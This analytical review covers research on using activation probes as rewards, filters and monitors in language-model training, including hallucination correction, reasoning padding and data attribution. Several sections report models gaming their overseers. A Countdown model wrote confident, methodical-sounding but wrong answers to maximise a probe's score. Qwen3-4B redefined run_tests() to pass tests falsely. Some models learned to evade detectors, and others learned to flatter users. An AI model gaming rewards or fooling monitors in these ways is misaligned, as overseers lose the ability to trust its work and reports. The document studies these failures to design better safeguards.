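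The original Gemma handled unsupported claims poorly. When Prasad and colleagues asked it about 1.14 million of them, it tried to correct 48%, kept 39% and retracted 13%. Gemini judged 69% of the retractions successful, but only 15% of the corrections.

### What the model gets rewarded for

During training, the model writes 32 replies to each flagged claim. A frozen copy of the original Gemma first checks the form of the replies. An illegible or badly formatted reply gets a reward of −0.2. A reply gets 0 if it is too vague, mentions the grading or doesn't carry out the action it announced. A reply that keeps the claim also gets 0.

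For the remaining replies, the reward is the correction or retraction probe's estimate of success, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95. Retracting is easier than correcting, so Prasad and colleagues lower the reward for retractions. They first subtract a penalty that grows while retractions make up more than 40% of the valid replies, then multiply the result by 0.65.

Later in training, this penalty led the model to retract fewer false claims and fix more of them. After 60 steps, the model successfully retracted 50% of the false claims that the probes had caught and fixed 3%. By the end of training, at step 360, it retracted 36% and fixed 17%. The original model retracted 13% and fixed 4%.

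### Why no gradient passes through the probe

Let π(y) be the probability that the model in training writes reply y, and R(y) the reward for that reply. Training maximises the average reward,

J = Σ π(y) R(y)

where the sum runs over all possible replies. Because the probe reads a frozen copy of the original model, R(y) depends only on the text and on weights that never change. When we differentiate J with respect to the weights in training, only π(y) has a gradient:

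∇J = Σ R(y) ∇π(y) = Σ π(y) R(y) ∇log π(y)

The second step uses the identity ∇log π(y) = ∇π(y) / π(y). It turns the sum into an average over replies that the model itself writes, so a sample of n replies gives an estimate:

∇J ≈ (1/n) Σ (Rᵢ − R̄) ∇log π(yᵢ)

Here R̄ is the average reward of the sample. Replies that score above average become more probable and the others less.

If the probe read the activations of the model being trained, R(y) would also depend on the weights, and the product rule would add a second term, Σ π(y) ∇R(y), which is the gradient through the probe. The toxicity penalty in the previous section relied on this gradient, but reinforcement learning usually leaves it out.

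A frozen copy doesn't stop the model from learning wording that the probe scores too highly. Suppose the model writes two corrections of the Babe Ruth claim equally often. One correctly gives seven titles and scores 0.7. The other gives eight, in a more confident tone, and scores 0.9. The average is 0.8, so the true reply has an advantage of −0.1 and the false one +0.1, and training makes the false one more common. The probe does make such mistakes, and gave one failed correction in the paper a score of 0.785.

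Prasad and colleagues also penalise departure from a reference model, with a weight of 0.02. By the formula given earlier for the best attainable model, if this penalty were the only constraint, the false reply could still become e^((0.9 − 0.7)/0.02), or about 22,000, times as probable as the true one. Training stops long before that optimum, and they also reset the reference model to the current one every 192 steps. The form checks rule out gibberish and vague replies, but they don't test whether a statement is true.

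The experiment described in *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's web summary, can show whether the model learned to correct claims or only to write replies that fool the probe. The summary concludes that "changing behaviour turns out to be far easier than changing representations", but the experiment can't show this because a change in the model's own activations earned no reward.

### Where the 58% comes from

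Prasad and colleagues tested the system on 999 new prompts with three random seeds. The appendix gives the number of false claims per answer, so we can follow the reduction step by step.

Gemini counted 17.5 false claims per answer from the original Gemma and 15.8 from the trained model without help from the probes. This drop of about 10% is the first part of the total reduction. Training seems to have rewarded only the short replies to flagged claims, so the improvement in ordinary answers is a side effect.

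The next 35% comes from placing the corrections in the answer while the model is still writing it. The number of false claims fell to 9.6 because the text after a correction contained fewer of them. The model may avoid building on an error it has just corrected, or the corrections may make it more careful in general.

The last 13% comes from direct repair. Of the 9.6 false claims per answer, the probes caught 5.4, and the model fixed or retracted 3.1. It also retracted or "corrected" 0.9 true claims. The net gain of 2.2 leaves 7.4 false claims per answer, or 42% of the original number. These figures count a retraction as a full repair, although the reader still sees the false claim followed by a warning.

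The table compares this with simpler versions of the system. In "Best of 32", the model writes 32 replies to a flagged claim, a majority vote chooses the action, and the probe picks the highest-scoring reply that takes that action. The figures are percentages of the original model's false claims.

| System | Trained model alone | Corrections in context | Direct repair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
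| Original model, corrections in the text | 0 | 26 | 5 | 31 |
| Trained model, corrections kept separate | 10 | 0 | 21 | 31 |
| Trained model, corrections in the text | 10 | 35 | 12 | 57 |
| The same, best of 32 | 10 | 35 | 13 | 58 |

The first row shows the result without reinforcement learning: using the probes to find suspicious claims and the untrained model to comment on them removed 31% of the false claims. Rewarding the model with probe scores increased this reduction by about 27 percentage points.

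A model could also make fewer false claims by making fewer claims overall. The trained model averaged 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original, so this doesn't explain the first 10%. With corrections in the text, the average fell to 59.1, but the share of claims that were false also fell, from 28% to 16%, so most of the reduction remains after adjusting for the number of claims.

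The model lost true claims because the reward for keeping a claim was never above zero. Before training, it kept between 29% and 44% of the true claims that the probes had wrongly flagged. Afterwards it kept almost none. The damage is limited because the probes are fairly precise. With corrections in the text, 85% of flagged claims were false, and the probes caught 56% of all false claims. With corrections kept separate, the figures were 88% and 61%.

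### Gemini as labeller and grader

Gemini labelled the claims and replies used to train the probes, and it also graded the final results with the same prompts and search tools. The probes learned to predict Gemini's verdicts, and reinforcement learning then rewarded replies that the probes predicted Gemini would judge favourably. A rise in Gemini's grades shows that the model didn't merely exploit differences between the probes and Gemini, but it can't reveal mistakes that the probes learned from Gemini, because Gemini would make the same mistakes when grading.

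One such weakness could be leniency towards vague corrections. One answer originally attributed a medical emergency to a particular car crash, with a date and a motorway exit. The model replaced this with a general statement about the causes of blood loss, and Gemini graded the claim as fixed. That grade seems reasonable for an invented detail. But if Gemini accepts general statements too readily, the probes will reward them and the evaluation will count them as successes.

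Label errors could also matter a lot. If Gemini made mistakes at the rates Obeso and colleagues measured for Claude, nearly half of the 28% of claims it called false would be true. The real proportion is probably lower, because Gemini had to reach the same verdict twice and could leave a claim undecided. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 labels by hand but don't report how many were wrong. A stronger test would have people, or a different model with its own search tools, grade answers from before and after training without being told which were which.

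### Do the probes still work afterwards?

After training, the system runs the probes on the trained model's own activations, which avoids keeping a second 12-billion-parameter model in memory. With corrections kept separate, the two probes that find false claims caught 61% of the trained model's false claims, compared with 62% of the original model's. This is encouraging for monitoring, but training never penalised the model for triggering them.

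The probes that supplied the reward are a harder case. Prasad and colleagues used them to pick the best of 32 replies, once with the original model's activations and once with the trained model's. The main text reports one seed for this test, but the appendix lists three. On average, the chosen reply fixed or successfully retracted the claim 55.5% of the time with the original model's activations and 55.3% with the trained model's.

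Goodfire takes this as an encouraging sign that developers can use interpretability in training without losing it for evaluation. But the test is not very sensitive to a decline in the probes' accuracy. A single reply from the trained model, with no selection by a probe, succeeded 52% of the time, so the success rate might have fallen by only about three points even if the probes had become useless on the new activations. An AUC for the reward probes on the trained model's activations would have been more informative.

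That three-point gain is much smaller than the gain for the original model, where picking the best of 32 replies raised the success rate from 17% to 31%. The probes may have helped less after training because the trained model's replies were more alike, or because its remaining mistakes were ones the probes couldn't detect. Reporting the probes' average scores for failed replies would help to tell these explanations apart, since high scores would mean that the model had learned to make mistakes that the probes miss.

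The result agrees with the harmfulness experiment by Fel and colleagues, also at Goodfire. In that experiment, the original probe kept its AUC when the training probe was used only as a reward.

### Costs and side effects

Scoring the replies with the reward probes for the first 300 steps cost $3,818 in computing time. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini instead would have cost at least $344,064, at $35 per thousand searches and one search for each of 32,768 replies per step. That is 90 times as much, but the comparison leaves out the labels that the probes needed. Gemini graded about 659,000 replies to produce those labels, which would cost about $23,000 at the same price. Including the labels, Gemini would cost about 13 times as much as the probes for a first run, and the ratio rises each time someone reuses the probes.

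Gemma itself could serve as a cheaper judge by rating replies from 1 to 10. When its ratings were used to select one of 256 replies from the original model, the selected reply succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 34% when the probes were used. In an earlier version of the project, training against Gemma's ratings made the model hallucinate more. The activations evidently contain information about a reply's quality that is missing from the model's ratings.

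Training had little effect on the model's ordinary abilities. The largest drop across ten benchmarks was on the knowledge test MMLU, from 69.2% to 67.2%, and the other nine scores moved by at most one point. Gemini rated the trained model's answer above the original model's in 508 of 999 comparisons.

Corrections in the text can also disrupt an answer. When asked about a real court case, *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the model retracted the claim that the case existed, then kept discussing the case and withdrawing what it had said. Prasad and colleagues found this kind of breakdown in about 3% of answers.

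### A correctness probe that ruined arithmetic

*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford course report from June 2026, describes a much worse outcome. Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, a game in which the player combines three or four numbers into an equation that gives a target. The report is student work that no journal or conference has reviewed, and it covers one game and one training algorithm. An advantage of using Countdown is that a simple program can check every answer exactly.

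The students first trained the model for 100 steps with that program as the reward. They then fitted a linear probe to the activations at the token that ends the model's reasoning, just before its answer. The probe predicted with an AUC of 0.98 whether the answer would be correct. Picking the finished answer that the probe scored highest out of 16 attempts raised accuracy from 55% to 67%.

They then used the probe's score as the only reward and trained for another 100 steps. The average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99, while accuracy fell from 57% to 32%. Accuracy hardly changed for the first 20 steps, but it had dropped to 39% by step 60. In a second run, which started from the model before any reinforcement learning, the score also reached 0.99 and accuracy fell from 30% to 17%.

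In the second run, the model learned to sound methodical. It opened with phrases such as "Let me analyze this step by step" and then used a number twice or reached the wrong total. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven markers of this style, including numbered steps and words such as "therefore" and "verified". After training on the probe, 100% of replies contained at least three markers, compared with 15% from the model trained on correct answers.

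These markers can't fully explain the score of 0.99. We calculate from the report's figures that replies with at least three markers had originally been correct about 67% of the time, compared with 61% for all replies, so the markers were only weak evidence of a correct answer. In the first run, the model reached the same score with a different style, rambling through many answers. The probe therefore had more than one weakness, and the markers may have accompanied other changes that affected it more.

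The report also claims that training gave the probe's direction a causal role. Before training, adding this direction to the activations affected accuracy no more than adding a random one. After training, accuracy was 8 points higher with the probe's direction than with a random one at one strength, but 5 points lower at double that strength. With about 100 test cases per condition, the standard error of such a difference is nearly 6 points, so these results could easily be due to chance.

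### Using the probe as a baseline

Yeung and Ramaswamy suggest that it would be safer to keep the exact checker as the reward and use the probe to compute the baseline, R̄ in the gradient estimate above, which is subtracted from every reward to reduce noise. The baseline for each reply would be the average probe score of the other replies to the same problem.

The policy gradient shows why this can't reward fooling the probe. For any baseline b that doesn't depend on the reply being scored, its average contribution to the gradient is

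Σ π(y) b ∇log π(y) = b Σ ∇π(y) = b ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. A bad baseline can make training noisier, but it can't change which replies training favours on average. The students wrote the code for this but never ran the experiment, so the claim that the probe is safe as a baseline rests on the mathematics alone.

Two compromise runs used both the probe and the checker. The first multiplied their scores to get the reward. The checker gives 1 for a correct answer and at most 0.1 for a wrong one, so a wrong answer that fooled the probe could earn no more than 0.1. Accuracy on the first answer was 61%, compared with 58% for training on the checker alone. The second run used the probe only to select which half of the attempts the model learned from, and accuracy was 60%. The gains were not statistically significant with one attempt counted per problem, but neither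 run collapsed.

The report concludes that results improve as the probe has less "gradient access". The term is misleading, because no gradient passed through the probe in any of these runs. The runs differed in how much the probe's score could raise the reward for a wrong answer.

### Why the two rewards may have worked differently

| | Prasad and colleagues | Yeung and Ramaswamy |
|---|---|---|
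| Weights in the model | 12 billion | 0.5 billion |
| Reward probe | Attention over the reply | Linear, on one token |
| AUC before training | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Activations the probe read | Original model's | Latest model's, updated each round |
| Penalty for departing from the reference model | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Other conditions on the reward | Form, detail, action taken | None |
| Final check | Gemini with web search | Exact arithmetic |

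The probe with the higher AUC failed. Both AUCs were measured on replies from before training, but reinforcement learning moves a model towards whatever replies score highest, including kinds that were rare or absent in the probe's data. A probe that reads a single token may also be easier to score highly on than one that reads the whole reply, but neither study tested this.

I think the task is the most likely explanation. Gemma could earn a fairly high reward honestly by admitting that it didn't know. Retracting a claim takes little skill, and the model learned to do it within 60 steps. On Countdown, a small model that already solved more than half of the problems could earn the reward honestly only by getting better at arithmetic, while changing its style was easy. If training takes the easiest route, as Neel Nanda argues, we would expect success with Gemma and failure on Countdown.

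Goodfire's extra conditions probably helped as well, by ruling out some easy ways of raising the score. The penalty for departing from the reference model also had 20 times the weight it had in the Countdown runs, and the learning rate was a tenth as high.

The difference in grading could hide a failure, but probably not one this large. If Gemma's corrections had become as bad as the Countdown answers, Gemini would have caught many of them through its web searches. Subtler errors could have gone unnoticed because Gemini misses them too.

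The effect of the frozen copy is harder to judge. In Countdown, the probe scored activations from a copy of the latest model, so its scores could have risen partly because the activations had changed. This could be tested with little compute by running the final Countdown replies through the original model and scoring them again. If the scores stayed near 0.99, the text alone would be enough to produce high scores, and a frozen copy wouldn't have prevented the collapse.

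## Probes that choose what a model learns from

Developers can use a probe's score to choose which examples, tokens or attempts a model learns from, instead of using it to reward or penalise the model. If they filter a fixed dataset before training, the model can't change the scores, so it has no incentive to fool the probe. In reinforcement learning, some incentive remains because the model keeps writing new attempts. Both kinds of filter have reduced unwanted behaviour, such as padded reasoning and compliance with harmful requests. They work less well when the unwanted concept is correlated with others, and sometimes a simple check of the text works just as well.

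### What a filter rewards

A filter on a fixed dataset uses scores from before training, as with the probe-judged toxicity pairs. In reinforcement learning, the filter applies to each new attempt instead. Let m(y) be 1 if attempt y passes and 0 if it doesn't, and let the reward R come from something other than the probe, such as a program that checks the answer. The gradient estimate from the previous section becomes

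∇J ≈ (1/n) Σ m(yᵢ)(Rᵢ − R̄) ∇log π(yᵢ)

Training makes a correct attempt more probable if it passes the filter, while an equally correct attempt that fails has no direct effect on the model. Training therefore still favours attempts that pass, including those that pass because the probe is wrong.

This pressure is weaker than the pressure from a probe reward in two ways. Once an attempt has passed, a better score brings no further benefit. A wrong answer also gains nothing by passing, whereas in the Countdown experiment a wrong answer could receive nearly the full reward by fooling the probe.

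### Filtering out reasoning after the answer is settled

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and often keep writing after the answer is settled. *Drop the Act* (Parekh and Goyal, 2026) calls the extra text "reasoning theater" and introduces ProFIL (probe-filtered reinforcement learning) to reduce it.

To label their training data, they split each piece of reasoning into steps and had the model stop and answer after each one. The commitment point is the first step after which the answer was correct, and every later step counts as padding. If a ten-step solution first yields the correct answer after step 4, the last six steps are padding. In one case the model first answered 1,200 and then corrected this to 200, so the commitment point was the correction, which didn't count as padding.

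These labels need no human annotators, but a lucky guess can put the commitment point too early. On a four-option multiple-choice question, a forced guess is right a quarter of the time, and the steps where the model then works out the answer would count as padding.

Parekh and Goyal fitted an attention probe to these labels, using activations from two layers of the original model, and froze it. Its AUC on new examples was between 0.92 and 0.99, depending on the task. During reinforcement learning, a frozen copy of the original model processes each attempt, and the probe scores the attempt's steps. If the average score reaches 0.5 (0.2 for programming problems), the attempt gets no reward and has no direct effect on the update.

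The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples eight attempts at each problem. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation to get the attempt's "advantage". Suppose two attempts are correct and concise, two are correct but padded, and four are wrong but not padded.

| Attempt | Advantage without the filter | Advantage with ProFIL |
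|---|---|---|
| Correct and concise | +1 | +1.73 |
| Correct but padded | +1 | 0 |
| Wrong, not padded | −1 | −0.58 |

The padded attempts still count as zeros in the group's average, which lowers it from 0.5 to 0.25 and gives the concise solutions a larger advantage. The padded solutions become slightly less probable on average, because the concise ones gain more probability than the wrong ones lose and the probabilities must add up to 1.

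The rule also unintentionally gives padded wrong answers a higher advantage (0) than unpadded ones (−0.58).

### What ProFIL achieved

Parekh and Goyal trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on school mathematics (GSM8K) and programming (LiveCodeBench), and a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on choosing software tools (ToolUse) and multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU-Redux). Both models already wrote out their reasoning before this training. For comparison, they trained the same models without the filter.

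In the table, "padded" is the percentage of answers that the frozen probe scored at 0.9 or higher. For ToolUse, it is the average percentage of planning blocks within an answer. Each cell gives the result without the filter, then with it.

| Task | Padded | Accuracy | Characters of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.6%, 0.0% | 77.8%, 83.0% | 2,351, 1,895 |
| LiveCodeBench | 26.7%, 7.6% | 21.4%, 18.3% | 12,382, 11,875 |
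| ToolUse | 52.7%, 46.8% | 52.9%, 55.9% | 1,248, 1,018 |
| MMLU-Redux | 1.6%, 0.8% | 62.4%, 62.4% | 4,973, 5,240 |

Only LiveCodeBench, where padded answers fell from 35 to 10 out of 131, gives strong evidence of an effect. The paper reports that padding fell by 11% to 100%, but the 100% is from GSM8K, where padded answers fell from three in 500 to none. On MMLU-Redux they fell by 50%, from eight to four, and there was no difference when the cutoff was 0.5 instead of 0.9.

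The LiveCodeBench result depends on whether peak or final accuracy is compared. The highest accuracy during training was 30% without filtering and 37% with it, which the paper uses as its main comparison. The table above shows the final models, where the filtered one solved four fewer problems. That difference could easily be chance, but the peak is also unreliable because it is the best of many noisy measurements. Parekh and Goyal ran each condition only once.

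The filter may discard useful examples. In the most padded third of the unfiltered model's LiveCodeBench answers, about 33% were correct, compared with 9% in the least padded third. Padding was therefore more common when the model had solved the problem, so filtering out padded answers leaves fewer correct attempts to learn from.

A simpler way to shorten reasoning is to subtract a small amount from the reward for every character. On LiveCodeBench, a penalty that took 0.3 points off the reward for a 12,000-character answer produced the shortest reasoning, averaging 11,349 characters. However, 37.4% of the answers were padded, up from 26.7%. Parekh and Goyal conclude that penalising length makes padding worse, but the increase is a little under two standard errors, so it's safer to say that the penalty didn't help. The comparison still shows that ProFIL did more than shorten the text.

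### Checking for evasion

As with the hallucination probes, this probe reads a frozen copy of the model, so the model being trained can't evade it by changing its own activations. The model could still evade it by changing its wording, and the percentages in the table might not reflect this because they come from the same probe.

Text-based judges checked the result independently. GPT-4.1 read 100 LiveCodeBench answers from each model without seeing the probe's scores, and rated 49% of the unfiltered model's answers and 73% of the filtered model's as faithful, meaning free of such padding. (The conference abstract of *Drop the Act* attributes the same 24-point gain to another judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.) A second judge compared pairs of answers and chose the one with more padding for its length. It picked the unfiltered model's answer in 71% of GSM8K pairs and 72% of ToolUse pairs, but in only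 57% of LiveCodeBench pairs. If there was one pair for each of the 131 test problems, 57% is compatible with no difference. Both judges found that padding fell, but the second found the least improvement on programming, where the probe had found the clearest improvement.

Parekh and Goyal also made new forced-answer labels for LiveCodeBench attempts and tested the frozen probe against them. Its AUC was 1.000 before, during and after training. If the labels are sound, this is strong evidence against evasion. A perfect score is surprising for a probe that had reached 0.928 on held-out examples, but that figure was for single steps, and whole attempts may be easier to classify. A new probe fitted to the trained model's own activations showed a similar drop in padding, from 29.0% to 6.9%.

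They also tried steering, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. At every strength, between 8% and 10% of answers were padded, slightly more than the 7.6% after ProFIL. But 8% were already padded without steering, so steering didn't help, and the comparison provides little evidence of how much the filter helped.

### Penalties and screening against reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing the task as intended. A developer who can detect some of these attempts can either penalise them or screen them out so that the model doesn't learn from them. ProFIL falls between the two, because it cancels the reward of a flagged attempt but doesn't directly make the attempt less probable.

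Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, studied this with Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on programming problems. A program earns 0.5 points if it compiles and 3 more if it passes the tests. The model can cheat by writing its own `run_tests()`, which replaces the real function that runs the tests.

An example shows how penalties and screening differ. Suppose that out of 16 attempts at a problem, six are hacks, two are real solutions and eight only compile. The detector flags five of the six hacks and none of the other ten attempts.

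| | Penalty of 3 points | Screening |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 1.06 | 1.32 |
| Missed hack, relative to average | +2.44 | +2.18 |
| Five caught hacks together | −2.81 | 0 |
| All hacks together | −0.38 | +2.18 |

The penalty makes hacking less common because the five caught hacks outweigh the missed one. Screening makes hacking more common, even though the detector works equally well, because nothing offsets the missed hack.

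Screening does less damage than a penalty when the detector wrongly flags a real solution. A penalty reduces that solution's reward to 0.5, which is below average, so the model learns to avoid it. Screening only prevents the model from learning from it.

An earlier round of experiments on the same programming task, with three runs per condition, found this trade-off. With a perfect detector, screening and penalising both held the hacking rate below 1%. Across all the detectors tested, the rate exceeded 20% after four of the screened runs but only one of the penalised runs. At equal detector accuracy, however, screened models scored about 2 percentage points higher on programming than penalised ones. In one screened run, the detector discarded more than half of the attempts, and the few hacks it missed then had a large influence on each update.

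In those earlier runs, penalties from a linear probe always prevented hacking. In the 2026 experiments, which had ten runs per condition, Wong and colleagues based penalties on either an attention probe or a text-based judge, the much larger model Qwen3 235B. The model still hacked in most runs with either penalty. Its final programming performance was slightly above the untrained model's with the judge and slightly below it with the probe, and in both cases far below that of a model trained without the loophole.

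The results may differ because the probes were trained on different data. The earlier probe was trained on examples of this particular hack, while the main probe in the 2026 experiments was trained on other datasets. When Wong and colleagues fitted a probe to hacks from three unmonitored runs, penalties based on that probe suppressed hacking both in repeats of those runs and in new runs. A developer can often get such examples by first training the model without a detector and seeing what goes wrong.

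They also simulated detectors with random errors by flipping some of the true labels. If a detector is right 90% of the time and the penalty is 3 points, a hack earns on average

3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

An honest attempt that succeeds 35% of the time and has a 10% chance of a false accusation earns

0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

Honesty therefore earns more reward. At 70% accuracy, the same calculation gives 1.4 for hacking and 0.65 for honesty. But the simulated 70% detector did at least as well as the real probe and judge, which had measured at least as accurate before training. The simulated detector's errors are random, so they have no pattern for the model to learn. Accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to how well a real detector will work.

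Wong and colleagues found that stronger and more frequent penalties suppress hacking better but are more likely to teach the model to evade the detector. This favours screening when the developer wants to keep relying on a probe, provided the probe misses few hacks. They also found that adding easier problems reduced hacking with or without a detector, presumably because honest attempts then succeed more often.

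### When reading the text is enough

In the programming task, a developer who knows about the loophole doesn't need a probe, because every hack contains a new definition of `run_tests()`, which a text search can find. Wong and colleagues wanted to test detectors for hacks that nobody has anticipated, so they didn't tell their judge about the loophole.

In a small experiment with arithmetic problems, a probe added little to a simple check. The reward program accepted a particular wrong answer, which the prompt gave as a hint, and a half-billion-parameter Qwen model soon began copying the hint instead of calculating. A linear probe on the model's activations detected the copying with an AUC of 0.998, but comparing the answer with the hint was correct every time. Before the model began writing, the probe's AUC was only 0.565, too low to give a useful early warning.

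The experimenter then changed the reward program to require several lines of working, hoping the model would learn to disguise the hack, but it learned to do the arithmetic instead. No hidden hacks that might have justified a probe appeared in this task, only obvious ones. The experiment used one small model and one artificial task, and a more capable model might find subtler hacks.

A probe is more useful when no program can check the answer and the alternative is to have a language model judge every text. The probe can then use less compute, and it may detect something that is hard to describe in instructions for the language model.

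### Tracing harmful replies to preference data

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* compares a probe with a text-based judge on a fixed dataset. It studies OLMo 2 7B, an open language model whose developers published versions from several stages of training. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example answers, OLMo refused certain harmful requests. After DPO on 378,000 pairs of replies, it often complied with those requests if they came with a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit.

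To find the pairs responsible, the researchers collected 150 prompts that the SFT model refused and the DPO model answered. For each prompt, they ran both replies through the SFT model and subtracted the refusal's average activations from those of the harmful reply. The average of these differences gave them a direction for the change in behaviour, which they use as a probe. They then computed the same kind of difference for every training pair:

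score = cos(v, h(chosen) − h(rejected))

where v is the direction of the behaviour and h is a reply's average activations. A high score means that preferring the chosen reply moves the model in the direction in which its behaviour changed. In the top-ranked pairs, the chosen reply complied with an offensive or explicit request and the rejected one refused.

The researchers edited the data, repeated DPO from the SFT model and measured harmful replies to 120 new prompts.

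| Change to the data | Reduction in harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the chosen and rejected replies in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove all data from four of the 20 models that wrote the replies | 84% |

Removing the top-ranked pairs didn't reduce performance on tests of mathematics, instruction following and unnecessary refusals. Swapping the replies slightly reduced performance in mathematics. Unlike removing pairs, swapping replies teaches the model the opposite preference, which may be why it worked better.

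For comparison, GPT-5-mini ranked the pairs by how much more toxic the chosen reply was than the rejected one. A third method used gradients to estimate each pair's influence on the behaviour. Both did better than the probe when the researchers removed only a few pairs, but the probe achieved the largest reduction overall. GPT-5-mini also graded the final replies, which, if anything, should have favoured its own ranking.

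The probe and the judge differed in what they targeted as well as in whether they used activations or text. The researchers built the probe from examples of the exact behaviour they wanted to remove, while the judge looked for toxicity in general. Adding a term for instruction following to the judge's ranking didn't help, but showing the judge examples of the behaviour might have.

Goodfire estimates that ranking the whole dataset costs about $30 with the probe, $320 with gradients and $500 with the judge. The $30 excludes the cost of building the probe. To find suitable prompts, the researchers generated 100 replies to each of 8,000 candidates from each model, both with and without the formatting instruction. GPT-5-mini scored all 3.2 million replies, about four times as many as the training pairs contain. The first use of the probe may therefore have cost more than using the judge, though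 a developer could probably find 150 prompts with far fewer replies.

### A reward as a product of concepts

The OLMo study started from a known problem. Bhalla and colleagues also look for problems that nobody has noticed yet, and compare filtering with other ways of keeping a model from learning them. They treat a reward as the sum of the logarithms of several concept scores, such as how helpful, polite or heavily formatted a reply is. By the formula given earlier for the best attainable model, the probability of a reply y is then proportional to

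π₀(y) × c₁(y)^(1/β) × c₂(y)^(1/β) × …

where π₀ is the original model, each c is a concept score and β is the strength of the penalty for departing from that model.

For example, suppose β is 1 and the original model is equally likely to write two replies. The first scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.5 for bold text, and the second scores 0.6 and 0.9. The products are 0.40 and 0.54, so training favours the less helpful reply because it has more bold text. If s is the logarithm of the bold-text score, the correction r′ = r − λs with λ = 1 cancels the bold-text score. This leaves 0.8 and 0.6, so training favours the more helpful reply. A λ above 1 discourages bold text, and a negative λ encourages it further.

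The correction assumes that the concepts are independent. If the probe for bold text also responds to tables, subtracting its score discourages tables as well.

Bhalla and colleagues compare this correction with filtering, steering and inoculation prompting. Steering adds the concept's direction to the activations during training, and inoculation prompting adds an instruction to express the concept. Under both methods, the model already tends to express the concept, so training puts less pressure on it to learn the concept. The developer removes the direction or instruction after training.

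In DPO, this means adding a term to the expression inside the sigmoid:

−log sigmoid(β[…] + λΔA)

The square bracket is the same as in the DPO loss given earlier. ΔA is how much more the steering or instruction raises the log-probability of the chosen reply than that of the rejected one. If λΔA is 1, the loss starts at 0.31 instead of 0.69, and its gradient is about half as large. The model therefore learns less from the pair, because the concept already explains part of the preference.

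### Five planted traits

To test the four methods, Bhalla and colleagues planted five traits in the training data of Llama-3.1-8B: cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence, avoiding conflict and a habit of bringing up goblins. They rewrote the answers to 5% of the prompts in the SFT data to show the trait. For 5% of the prompts in the DPO data, they made new pairs in which only the chosen reply showed it. The model learned every trait from this data, and it mentioned goblins in half of its answers to one set of test questions.

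They then found a direction for each trait from separate examples and repeated the training with each method. GPT-4.1 judged how often the answers showed the trait. Reward correction, steering and prompting substantially reduced all five traits. Filtering worked on the goblin trait, which depends on particular words that a single-token filter can remove. It was less reliable for broader traits such as formality, which is spread over a whole reply.

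They filtered tokens because removing whole examples would have been too easy a test. They had added the traits to the dataset themselves, so perfectly filtering out whole examples would have restored the original dataset.

### Style and refusals in real preference data

Bhalla and colleagues next looked for unwanted concepts in Dolci, a public dataset used to train the OLMo 3 models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns without labels to describe activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. They grouped related features and compared how often each group appeared in chosen and rejected replies. These differences accounted for 90% of the variation in how the groups changed during DPO. For changes on particular kinds of prompt, the figure was 58%.

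The results for formatting and refusals differed from those for the planted traits.

| Method | Planted traits | Formatting | Refusing harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Weaker for broad traits | Among the best, by token | Can block learning but not strengthen refusals |
| Reward correction | Effective | Among the best | Most consistent |
| Steering | Effective | Less effective | Better when applied to rejected replies |
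| Prompting | Effective | Less effective | No consistent improvement |

The formatting experiments targeted bold text, emojis, tables, horizontal lines or long dashes, one at a time, and counted all five with a text search. The best versions of filtering and reward correction brought the counts back to roughly their level before DPO, with little loss of general ability. But targeting one kind of formatting usually reduced the others too, and linear probes for a single kind behaved like probes for elaborate style in general. Sparse autoencoder features were more selective but removed less formatting overall, perhaps because several features each covered only some uses of bold text.

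DPO on Dolci also made models more willing to comply with harmful requests. Across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, reward correction was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without causing more refusals of harmless ones. Filtering can only stop the model from learning that compliance is better, whereas reward correction can teach it that compliance is worse if the developer increases λ.

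Bhalla and colleagues first added the refusal direction while the model trained on the chosen replies, many of which complied with harmful requests. This steering made the direction less effective, and they think the model learned to counteract it. Adding the direction for the rejected replies worked better, because it helped explain the refusals that the model was learning to avoid.

All the methods had trouble with behaviours tied to one kind of prompt. Models trained on Dolci learned to flatter users who shared speculative ideas about physics, write questionable fan fiction, recognise benchmark questions and invent links to support services. The best method for each behaviour reduced it on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant.

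Correlated behaviour elsewhere in the data probably explains why removing examples of a behaviour doesn't always stop training from reinforcing it. Bhalla and colleagues used a text search to remove the questionable fan fiction from the DPO data, but DPO still made the model somewhat more likely to write it. The SFT data contained many more such examples, and ordinary fan fiction in the DPO data may have been enough to strengthen what the model had already learned. Similarly, the model was already sycophantic before DPO, and increasing λ only reduced its sycophancy to about that earlier level, while also reducing its general ability.

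## Small input changes that mislead concept detectors

A concept detector that is right about nearly every ordinary image can still fail when someone deliberately makes small changes to the pixels. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial input. The network's weights stay the same, unlike in probe evasion, where training changes them. In tests on images of birds and knee X-rays, small changes erased more than half of the targeted concepts from the detectors' output without altering the predicted label. Training on altered images made the detectors much harder to fool, but the bird models then made more mistakes identifying species. Nobody has yet shown whether training a detector jointly with the network makes it more robust than fitting it afterwards.

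### How small changes add up

Suppose a linear detector computes z = w · x + b from a list of inputs x, and someone adds a small number δᵢ to each input. The score then changes by Σ wᵢδᵢ. If no δᵢ may be larger than e in either direction, each product is at most e|wᵢ|, which it reaches when δᵢ has the same sign as wᵢ. The largest possible shift is therefore

e Σ |wᵢ|

With 1,000 weights of size 0.01 and e = 0.1, the largest shift is 1. This shift can raise z from −0.5 to 0.5 and the probability from 0.38 to 0.62, so the detector's output changes from "no" to "yes".

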